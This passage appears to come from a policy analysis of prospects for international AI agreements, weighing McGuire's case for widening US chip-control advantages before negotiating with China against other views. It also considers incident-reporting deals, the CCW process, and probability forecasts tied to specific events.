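McGuire thinks it is too early for a deal. He argues that China's leaders believe they can catch up, so they will not accept limits that would stop them. The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He thinks an agreement made now would be impossible to verify, and Beijing would not fear punishment for breaking it. He therefore wants Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls first, so that its lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American models enough to want some limits on them, and would accept and keep limits of its own in return. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day Xi visited the White House in September, he still considered a deal extremely unlikely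 for now.

History gives McGuire some support. Mahmood notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed on equal limits when they were roughly equal, or when one side had decided that it could not win. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contradicts his broader claim that no two unequal states have ever made an agreement that held back the weaker one's development of a critical technology. Pressure helped get Iran to negotiate, as McGuire would expect, but the deal also required an offer of sanctions relief, and McGuire opposes loosening the controls on China.

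His timetable is a bigger problem. If tighter controls cut China's progress to half the American rate, the lead would grow by one month every two months. It would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18, and 32 months to reach 24. Even if China stopped improving altogether, which nobody expects, those increases would take ten and 16 months. Washington could not complete this plan and then negotiate before the end of 2027, except in the most extreme case.

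It is also unclear whether a wider gap would make China more willing to negotiate. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, yet it has not been willing to discuss limits on them. McGuire could answer that China's small arsenal is enough to deter an attack, whereas a country two years behind in AI might feel defenceless. That is possible, but a United States with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on itself. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a wider lead improves Washington's disagreement outcome as well as worsening Beijing's.

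Peter Salib shares part of McGuire's view. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will never agree to permanent second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that slows both countries. This seems the better use of an advantage, because a threat can work before anyone carries it out. China Books Review's *Before parity* similarly calls for the United States to hold back somewhat and offer conditional cooperation while it is still ahead.

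Others think that talks are worthwhile even without a deal. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, expected no treaty from the September talks but wanted the two sides to begin discussing how to slow the most advanced work. By contrast, a paper from the think tank NIPP (2026) rejects arms control for AI altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology that governments cannot count and cap as they do missiles, and that slowing everyone else down would only help China catch up.

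McGuire's strongest point is about verification, since neither country has a tested way to check what the other is training. That is a good reason not to sign a limit on capabilities yet. It doesn't apply to a hotline or a duty to report accidents, which would put the leading country at little disadvantage and don't depend on who is ahead. McGuire himself accepts a narrow safety dialogue. It seems wasteful to delay these measures along with the limits.

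### Dates that would suit AI better

The kind of date made little difference among the 22 cases, so renaming a date would achieve little. The agreement's scope and what happens when the date passes matter more. The interim deal with Iran and the trade truce are the best models because both were short-term agreements that neither side wanted to let lapse.

A one-year agreement on reporting AI incidents, renewable by mutual consent, would fit this pattern. Officials could update the list of reportable incidents at every renewal, which would partly solve the problem of speed. It would be better for the agreement to expire just after a planned summit than just before one, so that leaders could use the summit to extend it. The main risk is that one side eventually prefers to let the agreement lapse, as happened with New START. This risk is less serious when the text is short and both sides would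 lose the same information.

For a global framework, an early deadline for national documents seems more promising than a single deadline for a common text. Governments could publish their own rules for testing frontier models before the 2027 summit in Geneva, as they did with their climate plans before Paris, and an independent body could compare the rules at the summit. This would show how much the national rules differ, but it would not produce common standards by November.

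The CCW's problem is that states lose nothing by blocking agreement. Treaty supporters could change this by announcing in advance that they will open their own talks, and naming the host and month, if the experts' text for 2028 is not a protocol. That would make delay less attractive to Russia and the United States. The announcement would be credible only if enough governments were ready to take part, and the 163 votes in October don't establish that.

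An ultimatum would be a poor way to reach an AI agreement. A threat of tariffs or chip restrictions could get a government to negotiate within weeks, but it would leave no time to work out how to check compliance, which is the hardest part of such an agreement.

### Events that should change the forecasts

| Question | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| UN framework | A General Assembly decision naming a forum and someone to write the draft; the new Secretary-General repeating the date; American support for outside evaluation of models | No drafting group by mid-2027; an American vote against a mandate |
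| CCW instrument | Russia accepting "protocol" or "negotiate" in a 2027 text | Russia blocking an agenda again; willing states opening rival talks |
| US–China agreement | Rules for the incident channel; a signed memorandum on military crises; a joint AI text in Miami | The trade truce lapsing on 10 January; no sign of the AI dialogue meeting by spring |

If Washington dropped its opposition to global rules, the factor of 1/5 would no longer apply, and the forecast for a framework with oversight would return to about 9%. If there is no drafting group by mid-2027, that forecast should fall below 1%. If Russia agreed to negotiate a protocol and the United States did not object, the CCW forecast would rise from 3% to about 14%. It would still be low because the two governments could reject the finished text, as the United States did with the biological weapons protocol.

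A signed memorandum on military crises would raise the US–China forecast from 10% to 14%, because it would show that the two governments can agree to specific duties in writing. A lapse in the trade truce would halve the forecast to about 5%. The effect of tighter American chip controls is harder to estimate. McGuire's theory is that they eventually make a good agreement more likely, but by his own numbers the benefit would come after 2027, and until then they give Beijing another grievance to raise at the talks.
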